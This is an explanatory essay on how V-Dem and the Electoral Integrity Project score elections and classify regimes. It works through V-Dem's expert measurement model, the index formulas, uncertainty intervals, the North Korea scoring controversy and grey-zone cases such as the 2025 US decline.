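Suppose supporters of two parties fight in one town the night before an election, and fifteen people are injured. Two experts, Anna and Ben, know exactly what happened. Anna thinks fifteen is "very few" in a country of 40 million and answers 3. Ben thinks fifteen is too many to call that and answers 2.

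*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how V-Dem deals with such differences. The model places each election on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly, with higher values for more peaceful elections and a value near zero for an average one. Each expert perceives the election's position with some error, then chooses an answer according to personal thresholds. Anna's and Ben's thresholds might look like this:

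| Answer | Anna gives it for values | Ben gives it for values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| 4 | Above 1.4 | Above 1.6 |

If both perceive the election at 0.5, Anna answers 3 and Ben answers 2, so the simple average is 2.5. If Anna then left the project, the average would fall to 2, although nothing in the country had changed.

Someone who knew both sets of thresholds could do better. Anna's answer means the value is at least 0.4, and Ben's means it is at most 0.6. If neither made a mistake, the value is between 0.4 and 0.6, a narrower range than two identical answers would give.

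Experts do make mistakes, so the model also estimates how reliable each of them is. The probability that an expert gives a particular answer is

P = F((U − z)/σ) − F((L − z)/σ),

where z is the election's true value, L and U are the expert's lower and upper thresholds for that answer, and σ is the typical size of the expert's errors. F(x) is the probability that a standard bell-shaped random variable falls below x.

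For example, suppose the true value is 0.9, in the middle of Anna's range for answer 3. She answers 3 about 95% of the time if her typical error is 0.25, but only about 38% of the time if it is 1. The model gives more weight to experts with smaller typical errors.

V-Dem's model estimates experts' thresholds and errors together from the pattern of their answers over many years. An expert who regularly rates one step below the others probably has stricter standards. An expert who rates sometimes above and sometimes below them for no apparent reason is probably less reliable.

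Experts often give a country the same rating for decades. If V-Dem counted each year separately, fifty years of identical top marks would look like fifty independent agreements and make the experts seem extremely reliable. V-Dem therefore treats any period in which no expert changed a rating as a single observation.

### Vignettes and experts who rate several countries

Comparing experts' answers works well within a country, because they have rated the same events, but less well between countries, because most experts rate only one. Suppose every expert in a country with a history of deadly elections would describe fifteen injuries as "very few", but no expert in a quieter country would. The experts within each country would agree with each other, so their answers would not reveal the difference in standards.

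V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period. Between 600 and 700 of these "bridge coders" have rated 2.5 countries each on average. About 350 others have rated more countries, but usually for only a single year. If a bridge coder is stricter than the other experts in one country and more lenient than those in another, the two groups probably have different standards.

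Few people know several countries well enough to do this, so V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases. A vignette for the violence question might describe an election in which a crowd burned down a party office and eight people were hurt. Any expert can rate it because it names no country or year and includes all the information needed. If Ben answers 2 and Anna answers 3, they must be using the scale differently, unless one of them read carelessly.

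V-Dem writes vignettes that fall close to the boundary between two answers, because these give the most information about experts' thresholds. If experts rank the vignettes for a question inconsistently, V-Dem writes new ones. In 2018, it replaced about a fifth of its vignettes. Rating vignettes is optional for most experts, but often close to 80% of those who return for an update rate some.

These links between countries are still sparse. Where there are too few, the model's scores depend mainly on its starting point, which is the average of the experts' answers weighted by each expert's stated confidence. This amounts to assuming that all experts use the scale the same way. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out problems in comparing countries.

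Comparing a country with its own past is safer, but new experts can make this less reliable too, because someone who rates only recent years may have different standards from someone who started with 1900. So since the 2020 edition, V-Dem has asked new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. Their answers for recent years have since been closer to those of experts who rated the whole century.

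### From eight questions to one component

V-Dem calculates its scores with Markov chain Monte Carlo, as Mebane's eforensics model does. For each question, country and year, it records 1,800 possible values. The median is the estimate, and the narrowest range that contains 68% of the values is the uncertainty interval.

V-Dem also converts the results back to the original scale. If an election has a 90% chance of being in category 4 and a 10% chance of being in category 3, its score is 3.9. V-Dem uses such scores to sort countries into regime classes.

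V-Dem combines the answers to the eight election questions into a component of the electoral democracy index called clean elections. It uses factor analysis, which estimates a single underlying quantity that could explain why the answers rise and fall together. V-Dem (2026) lists how much of the variation in the answers to each question this quantity leaves unexplained.

| Question | Unexplained variation |
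|---|---|
| Was the election free and fair overall? | 30.4% |
| Were there other voting irregularities? | 32.5% |
| Did the government intimidate opponents? | 34.8% |
| Was the voter register accurate? | 43.3% |
| Was the election authority independent? | 48.4% |
| Did the election authority have enough staff and resources? | 52.9% |
| Did anyone buy votes? | 55.4% |
| Was there other election violence? | 64.0% |

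The overall verdict is therefore the best indicator of the component, and violence is the worst. This is plausible, because fear of opposing the government can keep an election peaceful.

Finally, V-Dem uses the bell curve to convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1. A country at the average gets 0.50, a country one standard deviation above it gets 0.84, and a country two standard deviations above it gets 0.98. The same improvement therefore adds much less to the score of a country already near the top.

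### The electoral democracy index

The index combines clean elections with four other components, which are elected officials, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression. Half of it is their product and half is a weighted sum:

Index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × E) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4),

where O stands for elected officials, C for clean elections, A for association, S for suffrage and E for expression. Elected officials and suffrage have smaller weights in the sum because a country can score well on both just by having the right formal institutions.

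The two halves reflect different ideas of democracy. In the product, every component is necessary, much as in Schedler's chain of democratic choice. If opposition candidates cannot run, letting every adult vote makes little difference. In the sum, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Coppedge and colleagues compare Switzerland before 1971, when women could not vote in national elections, with Italy under Mussolini. Swiss women could still organize, protest and read independent newspapers, so it seems wrong to treat the two countries alike. V-Dem saw no strong reason to prefer either approach, so it gave them equal weight.

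| Component scores | Product | Weighted sum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Suffrage at 0.50, the others at 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| All five at 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Clean elections at 0.10, the others at 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

A country that scores 0.95 on all five components gets an index of only 0.86, because the index averages their weighted sum, 0.95, with their product, 0.77. If its clean elections score then collapses to 0.10, the sum falls by about a fifth and the product by about nine-tenths, so the index drops by more than half, to 0.41.

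Moderate weakness on all five components can lower a country's score more than a serious failure on one. A country with 0.75 on every component scores lower than one that denies half its adults the vote but does well on the other four.

If one component falls to zero, the index cannot exceed 0.44, even if the other four are perfect. Coppedge and colleagues write that people tend to consider a country an electoral democracy in a minimal sense if it scores above roughly 0.5. Schedler's view that one gross violation makes an election undemocratic therefore holds at this threshold, even though half of the index lets strengths compensate for weaknesses.

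The same drop in clean elections also lowers the index more in a strong democracy than in a weak one. If all five components start at 0.95, a 0.10 drop in clean elections lowers the index by 0.053, but if they all start at 0.50, it lowers the index by only 0.016. A serious decline in elections can therefore be hard to see in the index of a country that was already fairly undemocratic.

Coppedge and colleagues report that scores from the official formula correlate at 0.94 to 0.99 with scores from several alternatives, including the product alone and the sum alone, so the choice of formula makes little difference to the general ranking of countries. But it matters a great deal for a country with one very weak component, like the one in the example above, which would score 0.08 with the product and 0.74 with the sum.

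### What experts judge and what staff look up

Most of the index depends on expert judgment. *Codebook* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) marks each question as either factual or expert-coded. V-Dem's own staff answer the factual questions using existing sources. All eight questions behind clean elections are expert-coded.

| Component | Main source | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|---|
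| Clean elections | Experts | Fairness, intimidation, vote buying |
| Freedom of association | Experts | Party bans, independence of opposition parties, repression of civil society |
| Freedom of expression | Experts | Censorship, harassment of journalists, media bias |
| Suffrage | Staff | Percentage of the population with the right to vote |
| Elected officials | Largely factual records | How the chief executive and legislators take office |

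The elected-officials component measures whether voters choose the legislature, and whether they choose the chief executive, either directly or through an elected legislature. Its inputs include whether the lower chamber is elected and what percentage of legislators are elected indirectly. V-Dem once relied on experts for some basic facts, such as how many chambers a legislature has, but later gave this work to research assistants. Experts still judge some of what happens in practice, such as whether the head of state really appoints the cabinet.

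The component counts even sham elections with limited suffrage and no competition, according to Our World in Data's *Elected officials index*, which reproduces V-Dem's definition. A country whose dictator is the only candidate on the ballot can therefore get full marks. If it also lets every adult vote, it gets full marks for suffrage too. With zero on the other three components, its index would be 0.125, all of it from formal institutions.

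V-Dem warns that the component is mainly used to build larger indices and is not necessarily important to democracy in itself. V-Dem relies on the other components to expose a sham. None of these inputs records who directs elected officials once they are in office, so a president who secretly takes orders from someone else scores the same as one who does not.

### What the uncertainty interval covers

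V-Dem publishes a 68% interval for the index and for each of its components except suffrage, which it treats as a known fact. To calculate the index's interval, V-Dem draws 900 possible values for each component, puts them through the formula and finds the narrowest range that contains 68% of the results.

The interval is wider when few experts answered, when they disagreed, or when the model estimates that they are unreliable. If each expert's typical error on the hidden scale were 1, and V-Dem knew exactly what each one had perceived, the interval would extend 0.71 on either side of the estimate with one expert and 0.41 with five. Real intervals also reflect uncertainty about the experts' thresholds.

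This calculation assumes that experts' errors are independent and cancel out on average. Pemstein and colleagues concede that the model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in thresholds. If all the experts believe the same false account of an election, the model will treat their agreement as a sign that they are right.

Suppose officials hide a fraud so well that all five experts place the election one point too high. The estimate will also be about one point too high, because even the model's starting point comes from the experts' answers. The interval will still reach only 0.41 on either side, so the true value will be far outside it. With fifty experts who believe the same account, the interval would shrink to 0.14 on either side of the same wrong estimate.

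Vignettes can't correct this kind of error because they show how experts describe facts that V-Dem gives them, not whether the experts know the facts about a real election.

The same experts also answer several questions about each election. An expert who hasn't heard about a fraud is likely to rate irregularities, the election authority's independence and overall fairness too favourably. V-Dem fits a separate rating model to each question, so it treats these errors as independent even though they share a cause. This probably makes the uncertainty interval for the clean elections index too narrow.

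The effect on the index can be large. If the clean elections component should be 0.50 but all the experts' answers put it at 0.95, and the other components are correctly scored at 0.95, the index will be 0.86 instead of 0.62.

Coppedge and colleagues argue that even a secretive regime cannot disguise the existence of an election, and that features which favour the incumbent are "difficult to obscure completely". This is convincing for biased television or a banned party, which the public can see, but less so for changes to the count, where experts may often know that something was wrong without knowing how much. In Mexico in 1988, many people suspected fraud immediately, but it was decades before anyone measured how many tally sheets officials had altered.

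Sometimes only one expert has heard about a fraud. That expert's low rating will pull the estimate down somewhat and widen the interval, but the ratings don't show that the dissenter is better informed than the others. If the same expert often disagrees with colleagues in unpredictable ways, the model will give that expert's rating less weight. V-Dem also looks for suspicious ratings, partly by comparing each expert's answers with those of others. It has removed fewer than a dozen people's ratings in over ten years, so it rarely excludes a dissenter. However, comparing experts cannot reveal a mistake that they all make.

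Outsiders cannot easily check whether experts share the same mistakes, because the experts don't record the facts behind their scores, as Seraphine Maerz of the University of Melbourne points out in a conference abstract. Five similar ratings may come from five separate sources or from one newspaper article that all five experts read. Maerz proposes that large language models prepare background information with references for experts to verify. This would make the scores easier to check, but experts who start from the same briefing might be more likely to repeat its errors.

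V-Dem's *Download the data* explains that experts can change their ratings for past years if they find new or more accurate information, so they can later correct a shared mistake. For example, if evidence of hidden fraud in a 2020 election emerges in 2025, experts can lower their ratings, and the country's 2020 score may then be lower in the 2026 edition than in the 2021 edition. This is one reason V-Dem advises against comparing index values from different editions.

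## How the Electoral Integrity Project scores an election

Unlike V-Dem, the Electoral Integrity Project (EIP) surveys its experts about a month after each election. Pippa Norris, its founding director, considers this more reliable than V-Dem's approach, which includes asking experts to judge elections as far back as 1900. *Constructing expert indices measuring electoral integrity* (Norris, 2017) argues that nobody can do that accurately.

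A survey taken soon after an election can miss evidence that emerges later. Bulgaria held an election in October 2024, and its Constitutional Court ordered officials to recalculate the results in February 2025. Experts surveyed a month after the election could have known about the fraud complaints but not about the court's decision.

The EIP invites political scientists and other social scientists with demonstrated knowledge of a country's elections, such as publications on them, to complete its survey. The response rate was 29% for elections from mid-2012 to the end of 2014, but only 10% for elections in 2024. According to Garnett and colleagues, the EIP received 375 responses on 57 elections in 2024, an average of between six and seven per election. The United States had 31 and Mexico 21, while Lithuania, Senegal and Chad had two each. For more than half of all countries, the latest score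 is based on responses from five experts or fewer.

Suppose experts' scores for the same election typically differ from their average by 15 points. The average of 31 scores would then typically be off by about 2.7 points, and the average of two by about 10.6. These figures cover only random error, and the total error could be larger if the few who reply have unusual views. Norris found that domestic experts rated elections more favourably than foreign experts did, the opposite of V-Dem's finding, so a score from two people may depend a lot on where they live.

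### Questions about eleven stages

Experts rate favourable statements about the election, such as "The process of voting was easy", and unfavourable ones, such as "Voters were bribed". The EIP reverses the scale for unfavourable statements so that a higher number always means a better election. The table gives the average score for each stage in 2024, using the questions that were in the survey before 2023.

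| Stage | Example of what experts judge | Average in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral laws | Whether the laws favoured the governing party | 57 |
| Electoral procedures | Whether officials managed the election well | 66 |
| District boundaries | Whether boundaries favoured incumbents | 60 |
| Voter registration | Whether the register was accurate | 58 |
| Party and candidate registration | Whether opposition candidates could run | 57 |
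| Campaign media | Whether television news favoured the governing party | 48 |
| Campaign finance | Whether rich people bought the election | 43 |
| Voting process | Whether anyone cast fraudulent votes | 65 |
| Vote count | Whether staff counted the votes fairly | 69 |
| Results | Whether the election led to protests | 66 |
| Electoral authorities | Whether the authorities were impartial | 59 |

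In 2023, the Electoral Integrity Project added more than a dozen questions to its questionnaire, including whether some groups voted much less than others and whether staff turned voters away for lack of identification. Including the new questions lowers the 2024 average score for the voting process from 65 to 52, even though the elections being scored are the same.

### Two ways to calculate the overall score

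Under its older method, an additive index, the EIP adds up each expert's answers to 47 questions and converts the sum to a scale from 0 to 100, according to QoG's *Perception of Electoral Integrity Index*. Each answer can change an expert's score by at most 2.1 points.

Norris defends weighting every question equally because governments cheat in different ways, so no single question is the most important everywhere. But she also argues that a failure at one stage can undermine an election, and a simple sum cannot reflect this. If a government barred its main opponent from running and experts gave full marks for everything else, the election would still score about 98 out of 100.

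The newer method follows a new definition of electoral integrity. The EIP used to define it as compliance with international standards and global norms (Norris, Martínez i Coma and Grömping, *The Year in Elections, 2014*, 2015). Garnett and colleagues now define it as a set of principles that elections should meet to empower ordinary citizens.

The first of these four principles, contestation, means that all parties and candidates can compete on fair terms. Participation means that people can vote easily, all groups take part and votes carry equal weight. Deliberation requires accurate information, a meaningful choice and good public debate. Adjudication requires fair rules, officials who follow them and an effective way to settle complaints.

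The EIP calculates this concept-based index by averaging the answers within each group of related questions, combining these averages into a score for each principle, and then averaging the four principle scores. A question that is alone in its group therefore has much more influence than one grouped with several others. The table shows the most that each answer can change the score of an expert who answers every question.

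| Question | Additive index | Concept-based index |
|---|---|---|
| Did voters have a genuine choice? | 2.1 points | 8.3 points |
| Was there informed public debate about key issues? | Not included | 8.3 points |
| Did anyone cast fraudulent votes? | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Did staff count the votes fairly? | 2.1 points | Not included |

Giving more weight to genuine choice is an improvement, but it is odd for a measure of electoral integrity to leave out whether staff counted the votes fairly. Fraud in the count can affect the concept-based index only through related questions, such as whether officials followed the law. Other weights are also hard to defend. For example, the index gives the same weight to whether a government kept opposition candidates off the ballot as to whether party leaders alone chose their parties' candidates.

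### The elections of 2024

James, Garnett and Caal-Lam (2025), in *Billions voted in 2024, but Electoral Integrity Project exposes cracks in global*, count 74 national elections in 62 countries in 2024, with 1.6 billion voters. The EIP's survey covered 57 contests in 54 countries. Iceland's presidential and parliamentary elections were both among the top five. The table gives the concept-based scores for Iceland's parliamentary election and the others in the top and bottom five.

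| Country | Score | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 86 | 3 |
| Finland | 85 | 6 |
| Lithuania | 85 | 2 |
| Uruguay | 79 | 9 |
| Belarus | 21 | 3 |
| Iran | 21 | 3 |
| Chad | 18 | 2 |
| Rwanda | 17 | 3 |
| Syria | 14 | 5 |

Even two or three experts are probably enough to tell Iceland from Syria. Smaller differences and changes over time are less reliable. Indonesia's score fell from 66 to 47, for example, but only five experts rated its 2024 election.

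The EIP finds no statistically significant worldwide trend since 2012. Its report's summary lists 21 countries as improving and 33 as declining in 2024, but a later chapter lists 20 as improving and 24 as declining.

The current dataset, Garnett and colleagues' PEI-11.0, ends on 7 December 2024, so it has no score for Russia's 2026 election. No newer release seems to have appeared by September 2026. Russia's latest score is 31, based on three experts' ratings of the 2021 Duma election.

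The EIP also reviews each year's elections with International IDEA. International IDEA's *Review of the 2025 Year of Elections* covers global trends in electoral integrity, new problems in running elections and examples of good practice.

### The United States and Georgia

The United States scored 54 for its presidential election in November 2024, and Georgia scored 52 for its parliamentary election a month earlier. Since 31 experts rated the US election and seven rated Georgia's, a two-point difference means very little. But the experts had quite different complaints about the two elections.

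| Stage | United States | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| District boundaries | 17 | 65 |
| Campaign finance | 40 | 39 |
| Vote count | 80 | 61 |
| Results | 72 | 29 |
| Electoral authorities | 70 | 43 |

In the United States, the worst problem was gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries to favour one party. This mainly affects elections to the House of Representatives, which took place on the same day, and has little effect on who becomes president. In Georgia, experts had much less confidence in the authorities and the count, and people protested against the results.

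The overall scores hardly reflect these differences. If American boundaries were as good as Georgia's, the United States would gain about three points on the additive index and roughly one on the concept-based index. Democracy Without Borders summarizes the EIP's findings as showing that elections are only as strong as their weakest part, but an average lets a good vote count offset bad boundaries.

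Scores for a single stage can also mislead. Experts give a lower score for results if losing parties challenge them or people protest, even peacefully. Turkmenistan scored 79 for results in 2023, although the same experts gave it 0 for electoral laws and 2 for its electoral authorities. Brazil scored 93 for its count in 2022 but only 35 for results, when the losing side disputed the outcome. A government that frightens people out of protesting can therefore get a better score for results than one that counts votes honestly but has its results challenged by the losing side.

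### North Carolina and North Korea

In December 2016, the political scientist Andrew Reynolds, who had helped design the EIP's survey, published an article headlined "North Carolina is no longer classified as a democracy". The EIP had surveyed experts on each American state, and North Carolina had scored 58. Reynolds wrote that this put it alongside Cuba, Indonesia and Sierra Leone. He also objected that the legislature had stripped the newly elected governor of important powers, but this concerns what winners may do in office rather than how the election went.

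Gelman (2017), a statistician, pointed out that twelve states had scored even lower. He also found that the EIP's 2014 scores gave North Korea 65.3 and Cuba 65.6, both higher than at least 27 American states. North Korea's election ranked 65th of 127, well ahead of those in Bulgaria and Romania.

*North Korean elections* (Terry, 2014) describes the election that received this score. Each seat had one candidate, and people voted in full view of the authorities. Voting against the candidate required using a separate box, which was dangerous. Kim Jong-un won 100% of the vote.

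The high score was partly due to the small number of experts who replied. The response rate for North Korea was 6%, or two or three of about 40 people, so a single respondent with unusual views could have changed the score greatly.

The questions also made a high score possible for a one-party state, because most of them are about how an election works and only a few are about whether voters can remove the government. Such a state may have a complete voter register, timely results and no protests afterwards. If an expert gave its election the worst answer to 15 of the 49 questions used at the time and the best answer to the other 34, the election would score 69, which is higher than North Korea's score.

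The survey's questions about procedure were only part of the problem, because they do not explain why North Korea scored 78 for campaign media. The state controls all the news there, so a well-informed expert should have given it close to zero. The respondents may have misjudged the election, or they may have skipped questions, in which case the EIP's practice at the time was to fill in the missing answers with statistical estimates.

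### How the project replied

In comments under Gelman's post, Norris wrote that there had been "some problems with the experts" on North Korea and that the case was "highly atypical". The EIP had already dropped North Korea from its 2015 report. In a longer reply, Norris said this was because there were too few responses, but a reader noted that Mauritania, which also had only two respondents, had stayed in.

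Norris also argued that electoral integrity is not the same as liberal democracy. This is a good objection to Reynolds's headline, because the survey was not designed to classify governments. The EIP warned that small differences between scores were unlikely to be statistically significant. But neither point explains why experts would rate North Korea's media so highly.

She defended the EIP's scores on statistical grounds, arguing that they broadly agree with other measures. Their correlation with V-Dem's electoral democracy index was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That still leaves about a third of the variation in one measure unrelated to the other, so the scores for a few countries could be very wrong. Gelman replied that anyone who singles out particular countries needs those countries' scores to be right, and that dropping North Korea did not correct the method that had produced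 its score.

Norris (2017), in *It's even worse than the news about North Carolina*, then argued that American elections ranked last among Western democracies. According to Gelman, she had earlier promoted Reynolds's article, which compared the state scores with those of countries, but now said the scores were not meant for that comparison. Her later position is more sensible, because experts on North Carolina may compare it with other states, while experts on Cuba may compare an election with earlier Cuban ones, and the EIP has no equivalent of V-Dem's model to adjust for such differences.

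The EIP had deliberately included one-party states. According to its 2014 report, as quoted by a reader of Gelman's post, the EIP reasoned that such states may run some parts of an election cleanly and efficiently, even better than new democracies with few resources. It also wanted a benchmark in case these states later allowed more competition. Both are good reasons to score parts of an election separately, such as voter registration, but not to give these states a total score that readers will take as a judgment of the whole election.

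The EIP now excludes North Korea and Cuba, because only the ruling party's candidates can get on the ballot there, and drops elections with too few responses. But two responses can still be enough, and the latest scores for more than 20 countries each come from just two experts.

Some of the most surprising scores have also disappeared. Gelman (2018) published a reader's complaint that Rwanda had scored 64 and the United States 61, even though President Paul Kagame had just won re-election with nearly 99% of the vote. In 2024, Kagame won more than 99%, and Rwanda scored 17. The new score is much more believable, but the EIP had changed its formula since the earlier one, and only three experts rated the 2024 election.

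Other scores are still hard to accept. Qatar, which bans political parties, scored 64 for its 2021 election, the same as the United Kingdom in 2024. Vietnam, where the Communist Party is the only legal party, scored 39 for its 2021 election, while Turkey scored 37 for its 2023 presidential election, in which the opposition candidate won almost 48% in the runoff. Vietnam also scored higher on contestation alone, with 42 to Turkey's 23. Three experts rated Vietnam and five rated Turkey, so chance may explain some of this. But many of the contestation questions ask whether parties compete on equal terms, and experts can more easily answer these unfavourably when the government faces a real opponent.

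## Where hybrid regimes fall, and whether expert scores can be trusted

The Electoral Integrity Project only scores elections, but V-Dem's data include a classification that sorts countries into democracies and autocracies. News reports about how many people live under autocracy often rely on this classification. Its rules matter most for hybrid regimes, because a small change in score can move these countries from one class to another.

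### The tests for the four classes

*Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) sorts regimes into four classes and gives the scores that separate them. V-Dem's steering committee has not officially endorsed the scheme, but the V-Dem Institute uses it in its annual reports.

| Class | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Passes all the tests for electoral democracy; scores above 3 out of 4 for transparent and predictable law enforcement, and for access to justice for both men and women; scores above 0.8 on the liberal component index |
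| Electoral democracy | Scores above 2 out of 4 for multiparty elections and for free and fair elections; scores above 0.5 on the electoral democracy index |
| Electoral autocracy | Fails at least one test for electoral democracy, but scores above 1 out of 4 for multiparty elections for both the executive and the legislature |
| Closed autocracy | Scores 1 or below for either the executive or the legislature |

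The liberal component index averages three scores, which measure how well the legislature constrains the government, how well the courts constrain it, and how well the state protects individual liberties and equality before the law.

A country must pass the two election tests as well as the index test, because otherwise a country with a lively press and rigged elections might still count as a democracy.

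Lührmann and colleagues added the tests on justice and law enforcement after an earlier version of their rules gave results they did not believe. It had classified Hungary and Tunisia in 2016 as liberal democracies, along with the United States before the civil rights improvements of the 1960s. The change was sensible, but it means the rules partly reflect what the researchers already thought about particular countries. Lührmann and colleagues also concede that the cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8 are arbitrary.

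### Competitive and electoral authoritarianism

The electoral autocracy class draws on two older concepts. Schedler's "electoral authoritarianism" covers governments that hold multiparty elections but manipulate them too heavily to count as democracies. Levitsky and Way's narrower "competitive authoritarianism", set out in their 2010 book of that name, covers regimes where elections are the main route to power and the opposition has a real chance, but the government abuses the state to give itself a large advantage.

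Opposition parties sometimes win under competitive authoritarianism. Zambia had become an electoral autocracy by 2013, according to the V-Dem Institute, yet its president lost the 2021 election and handed over power. Russia belongs to the same class, although no opposition candidate has a realistic chance of becoming president there. In 2025, Zambia scored 0.50 on the electoral democracy index and Russia scored 0.17.

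A country can therefore go from unfair competition to almost no competition without changing class. Finding out whether voters can still remove a government requires looking at the scores or studying the country directly.

### Countries near the line

North Macedonia in 2016, for example, scored 3.9 for multiparty elections and 3.0 for free and fair elections, well above the required 2. Its electoral democracy index of 0.53 passed the third test, so it counted as an electoral democracy. But the lower end of V-Dem's 68% uncertainty interval was 0.48, below the threshold for democracy. Lührmann and colleagues therefore marked it as a "lower bound" electoral democracy, meaning that it might be an autocracy.

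The V-Dem Institute calls such cases "grey zone" countries. In 2025, they included 13 democracies that might be autocracies and eight autocracies that might be democracies. The table shows four of these and Papua New Guinea.

| Country | Electoral democracy index | Uncertainty | Class in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 0.51 | ±0.064 | Democracy, grey zone |
| Malaysia | 0.50 | ±0.059 | Democracy, grey zone |
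| Zambia | 0.50 | ±0.059 | Autocracy, grey zone |
| Mexico | 0.47 | ±0.055 | Autocracy, grey zone |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.47 | ±0.056 | Autocracy |

Malaysia and Zambia have the same score to two decimal places and the same uncertainty, but one counts as a democracy and the other as an autocracy. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 44% chance that Fiji's true value is below 0.5 and about a 29% chance that Mexico's is above it. Papua New Guinea has almost the same figures as Mexico but is not in the grey zone, presumably because it clearly fails one of the separate election tests.

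Some doubtful cases fall outside the grey zone. Even when a country's whole 68% interval is on one side of a threshold, there can be up to a 16% chance that the true value is on the other.

The line between liberal and electoral democracy produces odder results. Canada ranks 23rd on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which combines the electoral index with the liberal component, and Cyprus ranks 35th. Yet Cyprus is classified as a liberal democracy and Canada as an electoral one. Canada comfortably passes the tests on both indices, so under the published rules it must have scored below the required 3 for law enforcement or access to justice. Poland lost its liberal democracy classification in 2013 because its law enforcement score fell just below 3.

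### The Democracy Report for 2025

The V-Dem Institute counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Allowing for the grey zone, there could be between 84 and 105 autocracies. About 6 billion people, or 74% of the world's population, lived in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies.

A few large countries strongly affect these percentages. Indonesia and Mexico, both grey-zone autocracies, have more than 400 million people between them. If V-Dem had classified them as democracies, the share living in autocracies would be about 69%. If it had instead moved Nigeria and Kenya from the democratic grey zone to autocracy, the share would be about 78%.

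India has an even larger effect on the share of people living in autocracies. V-Dem classified it as a democracy in 2005 and now classifies it as an autocracy, which accounts for about 18 of the 24 percentage points by which the share has risen since then. India's score of 0.38 is far enough below 0.5 that random error is unlikely to explain the classification. But the rise mostly reflects a judgment about one country, so it is weak evidence of how common democratic decline is.

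V-Dem counts a country as becoming more autocratic or more democratic when a series of small yearly changes in its electoral democracy index adds up to at least 0.1. By this measure, 44 countries with 41% of the world's population were becoming more autocratic in 2025, and 18 were becoming more democratic. The 18 include Zambia because its score was still higher than before its recovery began, even though it fell back into the autocratic class that year.

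Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Coppedge, Gerring, Knutsen and Teorell, defend the data in a commentary printed in the same report but consider some of the conclusions about global decline overstated. They point out that very different countries can share a class while similar ones are put in different classes.

They prefer to count each country equally. On that basis, the world average on the liberal democracy index fell from 0.374 in 2024 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. The United States accounts for about half of that fall, since its score dropped by 0.18, which lowers the average of 179 countries by 0.001.

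The report's preferred average weights countries by population, to measure how much democracy the average person enjoys. The American decline then lowers the world average by about 0.0075, over seven times as much as when every country counts equally. The population-weighted average is back to its 1978 level, while the unweighted average is back to its 1995 level. Both are correct, but only the unweighted average describes what happened in a typical country.

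### Why the United States changed class

The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on the V-Dem Institute's liberal democracy index between 2024 and 2025, its largest one-year drop in data going back to 1789. Its rank fell from 20th to 51st, and it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The institute gives these scores for the parts of the index that declined.

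| Component | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the government | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the government | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The first three make up the liberal component index, which ended the year at 0.75, below the required 0.8. If the legislative constraints score had stayed at 0.86, the average of the three would have been about 0.84, and the country would have passed this test despite the other declines. The experts' ratings of Congress were therefore decisive, unless the United States also failed one of the tests on justice and law enforcement, where its scores fell too.

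V-Dem's score for whether Congress investigates the government in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. A similar score for oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 to 1.4. V-Dem takes these scores to mean that Congress is now unlikely to question illegal or unconstitutional conduct by the government.

The United States is in the grey zone between liberal and electoral democracy. With an uncertainty of 0.06, there is about a 20% chance that the true value of its liberal component is above 0.8.

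The United States scores 0.74 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, far above the line between democracy and autocracy. However, V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 index still uses ratings of the 2024 election. The stable election scores therefore don't rule out interference with the electoral system in 2025. The November 2026 midterms will be the first elections under the current administration that experts rate.

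Even a sharp decline in those ratings might leave the country above 0.5. If suffrage and elected officials keep full marks and the other scores stay at their 2025 levels, V-Dem's formula implies a current clean elections score of about 0.90, which would have to fall to about 0.37 before the index dropped below 0.5. The country could also be classified as an autocracy if it failed the separate test for free and fair elections.

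Some observers already disagree with V-Dem's classification. Its report quotes Steven Levitsky, one of the two scholars who developed the concept of competitive authoritarianism, as saying that the United States now has some form of authoritarian government. The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, thinks the country is moving towards competitive authoritarianism. They disagree with V-Dem partly over definitions, since a government can put its opponents at an unfair disadvantage well before V-Dem's experts rate another election.

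### When datasets disagree

Lührmann and colleagues compared their division between democracies and autocracies with six other datasets, counting each country in each year as one case. Agreement ranged from 88.5% to 93.1%, and rose to between 91.7% and 96.8% when grey-zone cases were excluded. Many of the disagreements were over hybrid regimes, so these rates give less reason to trust the classification of those regimes than of clear cases such as Norway and North Korea.

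They describe their own scheme as generally stricter than the others, and it is in four of the six comparisons. But it was more lenient than that of Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights. In 9.6% of cases, they classified the case as a democracy and Freedom House did not, while the reverse happened in 1.7%.

Indices often disagree about a country because their rules differ. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland's dataset counts a country as a democracy only if power has changed hands under the existing electoral rules. This rule needs little expert judgment, but it classified Botswana as an autocracy in every year the dataset covered, because the same party had always won. V-Dem's experts considered Botswana's institutions democratic. In 2024, the ruling party finally lost after nearly six decades and left office peacefully. This suggests that the experts knew something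 the simpler rule did not capture, although it does not prove that the party would have accepted defeat in 1985.

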